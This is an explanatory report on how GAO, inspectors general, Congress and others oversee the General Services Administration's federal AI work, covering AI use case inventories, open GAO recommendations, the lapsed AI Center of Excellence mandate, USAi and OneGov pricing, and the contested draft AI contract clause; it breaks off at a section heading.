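# Outside oversight of federal AI adoption and the General Services Administration

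## GSA's part in federal AI and the bodies that check it

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods, technology and services for the rest of the US government, and since 2019 it has also helped other agencies adopt artificial intelligence (AI). It set up an advisory program, the AI Center of Excellence. It now runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' AI models, and OneGov, a series of government-wide deals with technology companies. Several outside bodies judge this work. The most systematic is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and can recommend changes but not order them. Inspectors general, legislators, advocacy groups, companies and reporters also examine GSA, and their powers differ widely.

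### Adviser, buyer and user

GSA has three roles in federal AI. As an adviser, it writes guidance, brings officials together and tells agencies how to acquire and use AI. Outsiders can check whether that advice exists and whether agencies follow it.

GSA has a wider reach as a buyer. It manages the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog of preapproved vendors and set prices from which agencies can order. In March and April 2025, President Trump told agencies to consolidate their purchasing in GSA, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials then rewrote parts of the federal purchasing regulation to require agencies to use the schedules and other government-wide contracts in certain circumstances. A clause that GSA puts into an AI contract, or leaves out, can therefore affect many agencies at once. GSA also leads FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of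 cloud services for government use, and is running a faster FedRAMP track for generative AI, according to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025). GSA is therefore both negotiating the deals and working to shorten the security review.

GSA uses AI itself, so it faces the same questions as any other agency. Whitman sorts its uses into three tiers: a chatbot for every employee, language models that some programs connect to their own software (to draft procurement documents, for instance), and some larger systems with AI built in. The last tier includes the face matching in Login.gov, an identity-verification service. GSA classifies the face matching as high-impact AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out AI law and policy, uses that term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects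 on rights or safety. The agency's rules call for an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests before GSA deploys a high-impact system. GSA's own officials enforce these rules, through a governance board and an oversight committee. The rules are useful to outsiders mostly as written commitments that an auditor can test.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) selected GSA both for its government-wide duties and as one of 23 large civilian agencies that had to account for their own AI. Doing well in the first role doesn't show that GSA did well in the second, and readers can learn little about GSA from a total for all 23 agencies.

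### The AI Center of Excellence

GSA began the center in 2019, a year before Congress wrote it into law. The center developed alongside a community of practice, a network in which officials from different agencies share experience. *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* (Babitch, 2019) announced the network in November 2019, although GSA's website now dates it to 2020. *GSA Centers of Excellence, JAIC Leverage Data to Accelerate DoD AI Adoption* (Sybert, 2020) reported that by July 2020 GSA's Centers of Excellence, the group of technology teams that includes the center, were working with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on the military's use of data and AI.

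Congress gave the center a legal basis on December 27, 2020, in the AI in Government Act. Section 103, which the U.S. Code's *Title 40* reproduces in its notes, lists seven duties:

- convene agencies, industry, laboratories, nonprofits and universities to discuss developments in AI;
- collect information on other agencies' AI programs and pilots and publish it online;
- advise GSA's administrator, OMB and agencies on acquiring and using AI;
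- help agencies apply federal data policies to AI;
- consult the agencies that set AI standards or fund AI projects;
- advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI;
- advise the White House science office on research and national investment.

None of these duties gives the center authority over another agency. Congress told GSA to staff it as far as practicable with existing employees, staff on loan from other agencies and outside fellows. Section 103 sets no targets and requires no report on results, so an auditor can measure little beyond whether the center exists and performs these duties. GAO's 2023 finding that GSA had fully met the requirement to establish the center is therefore not a measure of the center's results.

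The section also has a sunset clause, under which it "shall cease to be effective" five years after enactment, on December 27, 2025. The center's mandate has therefore lapsed. The Code shows no extension, though one passed in late 2025 might not be in the published edition yet.

GSA may still choose to run such a center. A separate statute of December 3, 2020 established GSA's Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program. Under the program, GSA helps agencies adopt new technology, at their request and for reimbursement. Congress allowed the program to cover AI, among other subjects, required a yearly report on it, and let it run until December 2027.

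It is harder to tell whether the AI center still operates as a unit. In January 2025 GSA (2025) still credited it with the *AI Guide for Government*, a handbook for officials deciding how to invest in AI and build the skills to use it. In the autumn of 2026 the AI menu on GSA's website listed USAi, help with buying, use cases, governance and the community of practice, but not the center. A general link to "Centers of Excellence" remained at the foot of the page.

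The community of practice is still active. Any government employee can join, as can contractors with a government or military email address. According to GSA's *About the community*, its steering committee has members from seven agencies and meets at least monthly. GSA lists a 2022 statute on the acquisition workforce, two OMB memoranda and two executive orders among the community's legal authorities, but not the AI in Government Act. The omission is consistent with a lapsed mandate but is weak evidence of one, because the Act created the center and never mentioned the community.

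These pages also use "SI" where readers would expect "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the change to a September 2026 order in which President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in its non-statutory documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name covers the same systems and does not change the statutes.

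### The rules GSA has to follow

Executive Order (EO) 13960, issued by President Trump on December 3, 2020, is the oldest rule still in use. It set principles for trustworthy federal AI and required each agency to list its AI uses in an AI use case inventory.

The AI in Government Act followed within the month. Besides creating the center, Congress told OMB in section 104 to issue a memorandum to all agencies by September 2021, after consulting GSA's administrator and others. The memorandum had to cover acquiring and using AI, removing barriers to its adoption, and finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then has 180 days to publish either a plan for complying or a written finding that it neither uses AI nor expects to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. The sunset clause applies only to section 103, so these duties continue after the center's mandate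 ends.

The Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022 temporarily made the AI inventories a statutory requirement, so a president cannot end them just by withdrawing an executive order. Section 7225 directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies, and publish it as far as law and policy allow. The requirement lasts five years, until about February 2028, and exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Act also requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and government data, a provision that expires in December 2027.

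President Biden added government-wide standards in October 2023 with EO 14110, and OMB issued detailed instructions the next year in memorandum M-24-10. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this did not affect what agencies had already done under it. Three days into his new term, Trump issued EO 14179, which started a review of those inherited policies.

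The review produced two memoranda, both dated April 3, 2025. OMB director Vought (2025) wrote the first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which is known as M-25-21. In it he rescinded M-24-10 and told agencies to adopt AI faster. He kept many of the earlier requirements, so agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer, update their AI inventories every year and publish compliance plans. Large agencies also had 180 days to write an AI strategy; GSA dated its own September 30, 2025, the last day allowed. Agencies must follow minimum risk practices for high-impact AI and stop using any such system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a federal AI system cannot rely on it alone in court.

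The second memorandum, M-25-22, governs AI purchasing and gives GSA duties that serve other agencies. GSA must work with OMB to plan public guides to AI procurement, within 100 days according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. It must also build an online repository where agencies can share what they learn from buying AI. In its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025), GSA promised to issue an internal directive based on both memoranda by December 29, 2025.

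OMB has since added a narrower rule, M-26-04, for purchases of large language models. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out a July 2025 order against ideological bias in these models. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to adjust their policies. The White House list of memoranda, which runs to the summer of 2026, includes all three and no replacements.

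| Rule | Date | Does it bind GSA in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EO 13960 (principles, inventories) | December 2020 | Yes; OMB cites it in M-25-21 as current policy |
| AI in Government Act, section 103 (the center) | December 2020 | No; lapsed December 27, 2025 |
| AI in Government Act, section 104 (OMB guidance, agency plans) | December 2020 | Yes |
| Advancing American AI Act, section 7225 (public inventories) | December 2022 | Yes, until about February 2028 |
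| EO 14110 | October 2023 | No; revoked January 2025 |
| M-24-10 | 2024 | No; replaced April 2025 |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | April 2025 | Yes |
| M-26-04 (language models) | December 2025 | Yes, for two years from issue |

### How a GAO audit works

Most GAO audits start with Congress, because a law requires one or members ask for one. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the 2026 review of AI purchasing. GAO can also act on its own, and it carried out the 2023 audit under the authority of the Comptroller General, who heads the agency.

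The auditors then choose their criteria, the written requirements they will compare agencies' actions with. In 2023 they used one AI law and three guidance documents. For the part of the 2026 review that led to recommendations, they used M-25-22. The choice of criteria limits what an audit can find, because an agency that meets a weak requirement passes.

GAO draws its evidence from documents, data and interviews. In 2023 its auditors checked agencies' inventories electronically for missing entries and obvious errors, and questioned the officials responsible. For a 2026 review that took eighteen months, they examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth, two of them GSA's, and read 44 contracts and agreements. Government auditing standards require GAO to gather enough evidence to give its findings a reasonable basis, but GAO calls the 13 cases a "nongeneralizable" sample, meaning that they illustrate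 problems but don't show how common those problems are at GSA or elsewhere.

GAO sends agencies a draft for comment before it publishes a report. GSA's reply to the 2023 audit appears in its own appendix. GAO does not have to change a recommendation when an agency objects. When OMB disputed one of the 2023 recommendations, saying it had recently acted, GAO kept the recommendation.

GAO addresses each recommendation to a named agency, whose head has 180 days under federal law to tell Congress and GAO in writing what the agency has done about it. GAO keeps the recommendation open on its public list until it judges the work complete or closes it for another reason. An agency can agree with a recommendation and still leave it open for years, so agreement is weak evidence that it has acted.

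### What the other checks can do

GAO is part of Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue to get them. GSA's inspector general works inside the agency but is independent of its management, and the president can remove the inspector general. The office's staff can investigate crimes and subpoena documents from contractors, powers better suited to misconduct than to policy. Both GAO and the inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress directed the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to identify what training AI audits would require, but it gave GSA's inspector general no such task.

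A congressional committee can compel testimony and documents, and Congress can change GSA's budget or the law. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so members of the minority mostly write letters, which GSA can answer slowly or not at all.

Advocacy groups, companies and reporters have no special access, so they work from published inventories and contracts, leaks, and records that agencies release under the Freedom of Information Act. They can also comment on draft rules and go to court, where a judge, unlike GAO, can order an agency to act. A reporter may expose in a day a problem that GAO would take a year to establish, but GSA does not have to respond formally to critics, and nobody keeps a public list of which complaints it has resolved.

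GAO intends to do more of this work. Will (2026) reports in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, published in October 2026, includes a goal to "assess the use and oversight of artificial intelligence". This goal covers the risks of AI, international competitiveness, and how well policies and regulations on AI deployment work. GAO also plans to evaluate federal technology purchases and monitor how agencies adopt new technology, both of which directly involve GSA's business. The goals Will describes apply across the government and do not commit GAO to any particular audit of GSA. Staffing may be the greater constraint, since GAO's information technology unit has lost many people, though GAO wants to hire specialists in AI and data science faster.

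## GAO's audit of AI inventories and compliance plans

In December 2023 GAO published a twenty-month audit of AI at 23 civilian agencies. It excluded the Defense Department, which GAO had recently covered in separate work. GAO examined how many AI uses the agencies reported, whether their lists were complete and accurate, and whether the agencies had met 18 requirements from law, executive orders and guidance. The auditors chose only requirements with clear deliverables, such as a document or a program. This made the results comparable across agencies but left out harder questions, such as whether an AI system worked well.

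### What the inventories had to contain

The rules for the inventories came from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology chiefs. Its 2021 template required five things for each use case:

- the name of the use, and the agency and office responsible;
- a person to contact;
- a summary of what the AI does, in at most 200 words;
- the life cycle stage, from four options: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year or more than a year;
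- whether to withhold the entry from the public, and if so why.

GAO checked the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB against this template, looking for empty or invalid fields. It also looked for duplicates, uses that turned out not to be AI, and research and development projects, which EO 13960 excludes.

Twenty agencies reported a total of 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, and the other three reported none. Agencies made 888 of the uses public. GAO counted the other 353 as undisclosed, including those where the agency had not answered the question about release, so the 353 figure doesn't show how many uses agencies meant to keep private.

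Only five inventories were complete: those of the Education and Justice Departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. Together they listed 19 uses. The other 15 inventories, which contained more than 98% of all reported uses, each had at least one flaw. Thirteen agencies left out required information. Nine included a total of 277 research projects. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

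Congress could not tell from these inventories how much AI the agencies were using, because 497 of the 1,241 reported uses (40%) had no valid life cycle stage. Agencies gave no stage for 346 of them and an invalid one for 151. Of the other 744 uses, 228 were in production and 516 were still in planning. In its summary, GAO describes most reported uses as planned, but those 516 are 42% of all reported uses and a majority only of those with a valid stage.

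The template was partly to blame for some of the errors, though blank fields are harder to excuse. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a life cycle stage, and its officials told GAO that none of the four listed stages fit and that the template had no "other" option. GAO replied that agencies had to choose from the list and could explain their choice in a comments column. The department also argued that the council's guidance allowed research projects that had led to a product. GAO accepted this and corrected its report.

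### GSA's own result

GSA reported 18 uses and made 10 of them public. GAO found that GSA had left out required information, entered life cycle stages that were not on the list, and wrongly included research projects. It found no duplicates and no entries that weren't AI. GAO did not publish how many of GSA's entries had errors. GSA was well placed to do better, since the council's guidance took its definition of a use case from GSA's Centers of Excellence.

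GAO nevertheless marked GSA's inventory "fully implemented" in the compliance part of its audit, where auditors checked only whether an inventory existed. They assessed its quality separately, so the compliance results alone make GSA's inventory look better than it is.

| Requirement | GAO's verdict on GSA, September 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an inventory | Fully implemented | GSA had one |
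| Publish the inventory | Fully implemented | GSA had posted a public version |
| Name a responsible AI official | Fully implemented | GSA had named one |
| Plan for inventory updates and compliance | Not implemented | GSA had no plan |
| Plan for regulating AI | Not applicable | GSA reported no power to regulate AI |
| Plan for following OMB's guidance on buying and using AI | Pending | OMB had not issued the guidance |
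| Create the AI Center of Excellence | Implemented | GSA had created it in 2019 |
| Create an AI track in a fellowship program | Implemented | GSA had created it in March 2020 |

GSA's lack of a compliance plan was the more serious failure. EO 13960 required agencies to review the AI they were using and plan how to bring each application into line with the order or retire it. GAO also expected the plan to cover yearly updates of the inventory. The plans were due in August 2022. A year later, ten agencies had one, two had part of one, and eight, including GSA, had none.

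GSA officials told GAO that they would write the plan after an expected executive order and OMB memorandum, and gave no date. Waiting for new rules made some sense in the autumn of 2023, but the plan was already a year overdue by then, and ten agencies had finished theirs under the existing rules.

### The verdict on the AI Center of Excellence

GSA did better on its duties to other agencies. GAO marked the requirement to create the AI Center of Excellence as implemented, because GSA had set up the center before Congress required it. Under the law, the center was also meant to help agencies adopt AI and improve their "cohesion and competency" in using it.

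GAO also confirmed that the center had held government-wide events, hosted working groups and published a monthly newsletter for people who work on AI. It noted that the related community of practice had about 1,200 members from 60 agencies in October 2023.

These facts show the center's activity and reach, but not whether agencies became more competent with AI or whether any agency adopted a system faster or more safely because of the center. To measure that, GAO would have needed to compare agencies that used the center's help with those that didn't, or at least ask officials what they had done differently as a result. The same limit applies to the fellowship program, which brings technologists into government for one or two years. GAO confirmed that GSA had set up an AI track, but its statement that GSA's efforts "should" improve public services is an expectation rather than a finding.

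In GSA's compliance plan of September 2025, three months before the center's legal mandate lapsed, Whitman described the center as active and said it offered agencies technical support and safe environments for testing AI. He gave no figures for how many agencies used these services or what they gained.

### How OMB's missed deadline held up the plans

OMB missed the AI in Government Act's September 2021 deadline for guidance on buying and using AI, and by November 2023 it had issued only a draft. The 180-day period for agencies to publish their own plans therefore had not begun. GAO marked this requirement as pending for the agencies and put the responsibility on OMB. A few agencies went ahead without the guidance, including NASA, which published a framework for the ethical use of AI in April 2021.

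OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, according to GAO's later report on generative AI. That was two and a half years late. Agencies' plans were therefore due in late September 2024. OMB replaced the memorandum about six months after that deadline, so agencies had to prepare another round of plans.

This delay explains why GSA had no plan under the AI in Government Act, but not why it lacked the plan separately required by EO 13960, since that requirement did not depend on OMB's memorandum.

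### The recommendations to GSA

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including 15 to fix an agency's inventory. Two of the 35 were for GSA. In recommendation 31, GAO asked GSA to write the missing plan for bringing each AI application into compliance with EO 13960 or retiring it. In recommendation 32, GAO asked GSA to add the required information to its inventory and make sure the entries followed the instructions.

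GSA agreed with both. In January 2024 it sent GAO a letter setting out what it would do, with target dates of September 30, 2024, for the plan and November 29, 2024, for the inventory.

In April 2026 GAO's public list still showed both recommendations as open. It showed only four of the 35 as closed: one to OMB, two to the Office of Personnel Management and one to the Transportation Department. None of the four concerned an inventory. The open status means that GAO had not accepted GSA's work as complete, but GSA may have made progress that the list doesn't record, because the list's notes stop in 2024 and those on GSA mention nothing after the January letter.

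The evidence on recommendation 32 is firmer. In July 2025, GAO reported that its inventory recommendations to nine agencies, including GSA, were all still open, eight months after GSA's own target date. GAO did not mention recommendation 31 there, so the last dated information on it is from January 2024.

Agencies with open recommendations had made very different amounts of progress. OMB's main recommendation remained open in May 2024 only because a template for agencies' plans was missing. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had submitted new inventories, but GAO still found gaps in them. The Labor Department had sent no update. GSA was in between, with a letter of intent and target dates but no recorded result.

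In September 2025, GAO published a wider survey of federal AI rules. It identified 94 government-wide requirements, compared with the 18 it had tested in 2023, and gave GSA's duty to create the center as an example. The growing number of rules makes each one harder for auditors to track.

### GSA's 2025 plan compared with GAO's requests

GSA's compliance plan of September 30, 2025 covers much of what GAO had asked for, although GSA wrote it to satisfy OMB memorandum M-25-21 rather than EO 13960.

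The plan goes further than recommendation 32 on the inventory. Every year, GSA's Chief AI Officer asks all offices to list their current and planned AI, whatever its size, using a standard template. The officer also oversees periodic reviews and audits of the list. Whitman also describes checking other records, such as security authorizations, technology purchase reviews and new software requests, for AI that offices failed to report. GAO's audit did not include such a search for missing entries.

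GSA wrongly listed research projects in 2022, and that error could recur. Its internal inventory covers pilots and research projects as well as working systems, so staff must remove anything that OMB's reporting rules exclude before they submit the list. The plan also states that GSA has found no AI uses exempt from individual listing. That may be correct under the current rules, but the 2022 error is a reason to check it.

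GSA now has a procedure for shutting down AI that breaks the rules. Its governance board issues a termination order, then staff cut off access, secure or destroy the data, and review what went wrong. Systems in production must also register again every year. Much of this resembles what GAO asked for in recommendation 31, but the shutdown procedure applies to high-impact AI, and GAO wanted a plan covering each AI application. GSA's plan also describes a process without reporting the result of reviewing any particular system, so GAO could reasonably ask for more before closing the recommendation.

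In July 2025, GAO said the inventory recommendation was still open. The plan came two months later, and GSA has since added a 2025 inventory to its website, so GAO's statement doesn't show whether GSA has now fixed the problem.

### What later inventories show

GAO examined the inventories again in a July 2025 report on the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, at 12 agencies. Eleven of the agencies had to file inventories. The AI uses they listed rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and the generative AI uses among them rose from 32 to 282.

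The total is hard to interpret because agencies probably changed what they counted. The same 11 agencies had reported 1,103 uses for fiscal year 2022, according to figures in GAO's 2023 audit, so their reported total fell by almost half and then returned to nearly the same level. NASA's count went from 390 to 33 and then to 18. Agencies are unlikely to have abandoned hundreds of AI systems in a year. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that a clearer definition of research and development had reduced their 2024 totals. The rise in generative AI is easier to believe because the tools had only recently become widely available.

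GSA's numbers are just as erratic:

| Inventory year | Uses GSA reported | Generative AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18 | Not counted separately |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 24 | 2 |

GAO does not explain why GSA's count was zero. GSA may have reclassified its earlier entries as research or failed to submit a list, or OMB's combined file may have left GSA out. The rise from 0 to 24 is therefore weak evidence that GSA's use of AI grew. A higher count also does not mean a better inventory. GAO still found duplicates and empty fields across the agencies' lists and considered the data reliable enough only for a general overview.

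GSA officials also told GAO what was slowing their use of generative AI: existing federal policies, a lack of funding and technical resources, and the difficulty of keeping rules on acceptable use up to date. Officials from GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs said the time taken by FedRAMP security reviews had delayed their purchases of commercial tools. GSA itself runs FedRAMP and is responsible for reducing those delays.

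In the newest government-wide count, agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70% more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. This count covers more agencies than the 11 in GAO's, so the two can't be combined into one trend.

### The Small Business Administration's missing inventory

These counts depend on agencies reporting their AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) told GAO during the 2023 audit that it had no AI uses. GAO marked the inventory requirement as not applicable and made no recommendation to the agency.

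In May 2026 GAO reported that SBA had not consistently published the AI inventory the law requires. SBA published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. FedScoop reported from GAO's findings that SBA had been using AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a machine-learning tool, since discontinued, to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. SBA gave GAO an internal list from 2024 with 21 uses, and said that by March 2025 it had paused, retired or never deployed each one.

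SBA posted its first public inventory in March 2026, about two months after the deadline. It listed seven uses, all at an early stage. GAO recommended that SBA set up policies for reporting its AI, and SBA agreed.

The new inventory was also incomplete. In September 2026, SBA's inspector general pointed out that it omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact AI because it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. SBA managers disagreed, although the agency had no working process for deciding which uses were high-impact. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect AI uses from every office and update the inventory at least once a year.

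The case shows a weakness in GAO's 2023 method, which could not detect systems that agencies left out. The auditors compared each list with a template, so they could find blank fields, but an agency that reported nothing had no entries to check. An inspector general is more likely to notice missing systems. GSA's plan to search its purchasing and security records could also find them, if GSA carries it out and lets outsiders see the results.

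Members of Congress have also taken up GAO's findings on SBA. One House bill, H.R. 8664, would require SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and to submit a plan for doing so within 45 days of enactment. Another, the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, would require SBA to report on its use of AI. A House committee sent it to the full House in June 2026.

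## GAO's review of AI purchasing and the dispute over GSA's contract terms

GAO's April 2026 report, GAO-26-107859, examined how agencies buy AI, whereas its inventory audits covered the AI they already had. GAO studied 13 purchases closely: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. The purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they are not a representative sample.

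GSA's two cases were USAi and a chatbot inside the software it uses to track the upkeep of buildings and equipment.

### The chatbot GSA had not asked for

GSA bought the maintenance software to track repairs. The vendor added a customer-support chatbot, but GSA officials told GAO that none of their requirements called for it.

GAO used the case to illustrate a trade-off between speed and control. An agency that starts from its own needs can decide deliberately and write AI terms into the contract, but this can take so long that the technology changes in the meantime. If the agency instead accepts what a vendor offers, it gets new features quickly but may have no contract terms to protect it from rising costs or "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. GAO did not report that either problem had occurred with GSA's chatbot.

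### Six problems in buying AI

GAO also asked officials at the four agencies and the Commerce Department what made AI hard to buy. It kept the problems that most of the five agencies raised, grouped them into six areas, and confirmed that all five faced them. For each area, GAO described what GSA had done about the problem on USAi.

| Problem | Example from another agency | What GSA did on USAi |
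|---|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor | Senior AI, privacy and cybersecurity officials worked together |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | Emergency managers couldn't share a model's damage assessments because they had not obtained the rights | GSA wrote a privacy policy and contract terms on who owns the data |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award | GSA offered several companies' models through one platform |
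| Unclear requirements | Early contracts for Maven, a military image-analysis program, were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliverables | GSA reused terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases |
| Testing | Federal standards officials said no universal AI tests exist yet | GSA tested several companies' models repeatedly |
| Unpredictable prices | The Army rejected a license offer of about $300,000 per vehicle per year | GSA sought to pay for use instead of buying licenses |

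GAO credited three of the USAi practices in some detail. GSA's contract language restricts vendors' access to employees' prompts and the chatbot's answers. GSA staff ran a set of performance tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. GSA officials also preferred usage-based pricing because they expected most employees to use the tool lightly, and they structured prices so that agencies would not overpay for simple prompts.

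These practices are sensible, but GAO drew them from GSA's documents and interviews with GSA staff. GAO did not measure whether the tests identified weak models or whether usage-based pricing saved money.

### The repository and the missing lessons

GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies' AI policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to share these lessons, including standard contract language, through a repository that GSA had to build. GSA was building the repository but did not require its own buyers to contribute to it, even though its *AI Guide for Government* had since 2022 recommended using lessons learned.

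VA provided the clearest example of what agencies lose when they don't record lessons. It retired a tool for detecting suicide risk in January 2023 after deciding that the small improvement over existing tools did not justify the price. Officials wrote down no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases under way for the same purpose. GAO gave no comparable example of a mistake repeated at GSA.

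GAO tested the policies in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. GSA had promised a new directive by that deadline. GSA later agreed with GAO's recommendation, which suggests that the directive, if GSA issued it, did not close the gap.

GAO recommended that GSA's administrator have the Chief Acquisition Officer change agency policy to require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. GSA agreed and described plans to comply. In July 2026, GAO still listed this recommendation and the matching ones to the other three agencies as open, with no action recorded on any of them. GSA's formal reply to Congress was not due until about October 10, so the July status is weak evidence of delay.

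### OneGov, USAi and their prices

Under OneGov, GSA negotiates a price with a company for the whole government, and agencies can then order without negotiating separately. GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, and its officials told GAO they might add other vendors.

In *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, Will (2026) reported in early September that these first AI deals, for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, would expire at the end of the month, with no clear public plan for what came next. A GSA official had said in August that some companies, including AI companies, had agreed to extend their offers and that others were preparing new ones.

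Anthropic then extended its offer of Claude at $1 per user to October 31, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). On October 27, GSA announced a 40% discount on token-based usage with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure usage. An agency that takes the new offer will pay more as its staff use Claude more, so its costs will be harder to predict than at $1 per user.

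Reported savings from GSA's OneGov initiative had passed $1.6 billion by August 2026, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026). In its April report, which came out before that figure, GAO repeated GSA's account of OneGov's benefits, such as transparent prices and faster purchases, but did not audit any savings. To check the total, an auditor would need to know what agencies would otherwise have bought. A $1 license looks like a large saving against the list price, even if the agency would never have paid that price or its staff never log in. The auditor would also have to count what agencies pay once an introductory offer ends.

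GSA opened USAi to agencies at no charge in August 2025. Since September 2026 it has charged a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning agencies pay for the models they use and pay GSA for running the platform. GSA did not answer Will's questions about how much the fee would be.

In October, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued that the platform saves each agency months because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying, testing and security approval (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). This is plausible, given how many officials complained to GAO about slow purchasing. But Palmer did not directly address the new charges, and an agency can't tell whether the platform is good value until it knows the fee. Palmer also expects wider use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. GSA preferred usage pricing because it expected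 most employees to use little, and heavy use of agents would undercut that reasoning.

### The first draft of the AI clause

Officials at all the agencies GAO reviewed said vetted contract terms would help them, and VA staff wanted standard language for the whole government. GSA was already drafting such language. On March 6, 2026, it published a proposed clause for AI contracts, citing M-25-22 as its basis, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA planned to use the clause in the Federal Supply Schedule and its other government-wide contracts.

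GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into an AI system and the system produced for them. Companies could not use this data for marketing or to train or improve models. They had to keep it apart from other customers' data, log any human access to it, and delete it when the contract ended.

GSA also required companies to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a company's own discretionary policies. GSA added that companies would not have to retrain a model to comply.

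This language appeared soon after a public dispute over the same question. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the Pentagon had reportedly demanded that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but a judge later ruled the ban unlawful. The similar wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dispute influenced the clause.

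The third group of terms carried out the president's 2025 order on ideological bias. Under the "unbiased AI principles", a system had to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The government could test systems with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret. If the government ended a contract because a system violated the principles, the company would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system.

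GSA also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), pointing out that American AI companies use overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source software from around the world. Read literally, the ban could have excluded the American companies it was supposed to favor.

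GSA quickly gave way on timing, extending the comment deadline from March 20 to April 3 and leaving the clause out of the next mass update of its schedule contracts.

### The June revision and the objections to it

GSA published a new draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft narrowed the subject from AI in general to large language models, and GSA asked for comments by August 3. The Professional Services Council, or PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, welcomed a narrower license for the government, better protection of companies' intellectual property, and a risk-based check on foreign ownership. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also limited what a company would owe if the government ended its contract, and promised written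 notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

The main dispute then moved to who had to comply. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties extended through a model's whole supply chain, to developers and service providers that might have no contract with the government.

More than 75 comments arrived by the deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from several companies. The chipmaker Nvidia objected on behalf of publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These publishers may never receive government data, and they have no practical way to carry out duties about data they don't hold. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible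 for models it doesn't control. Palantir also asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA.

All of these companies had a commercial interest in lighter duties, but their argument about control is still strong, because a duty that a company cannot carry out does not protect government data. GSA is also reasonably concerned that an agency may have no one to hold responsible for a model if the main contractor supplying it isn't responsible.

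In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups named the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern.

### What GSA changed

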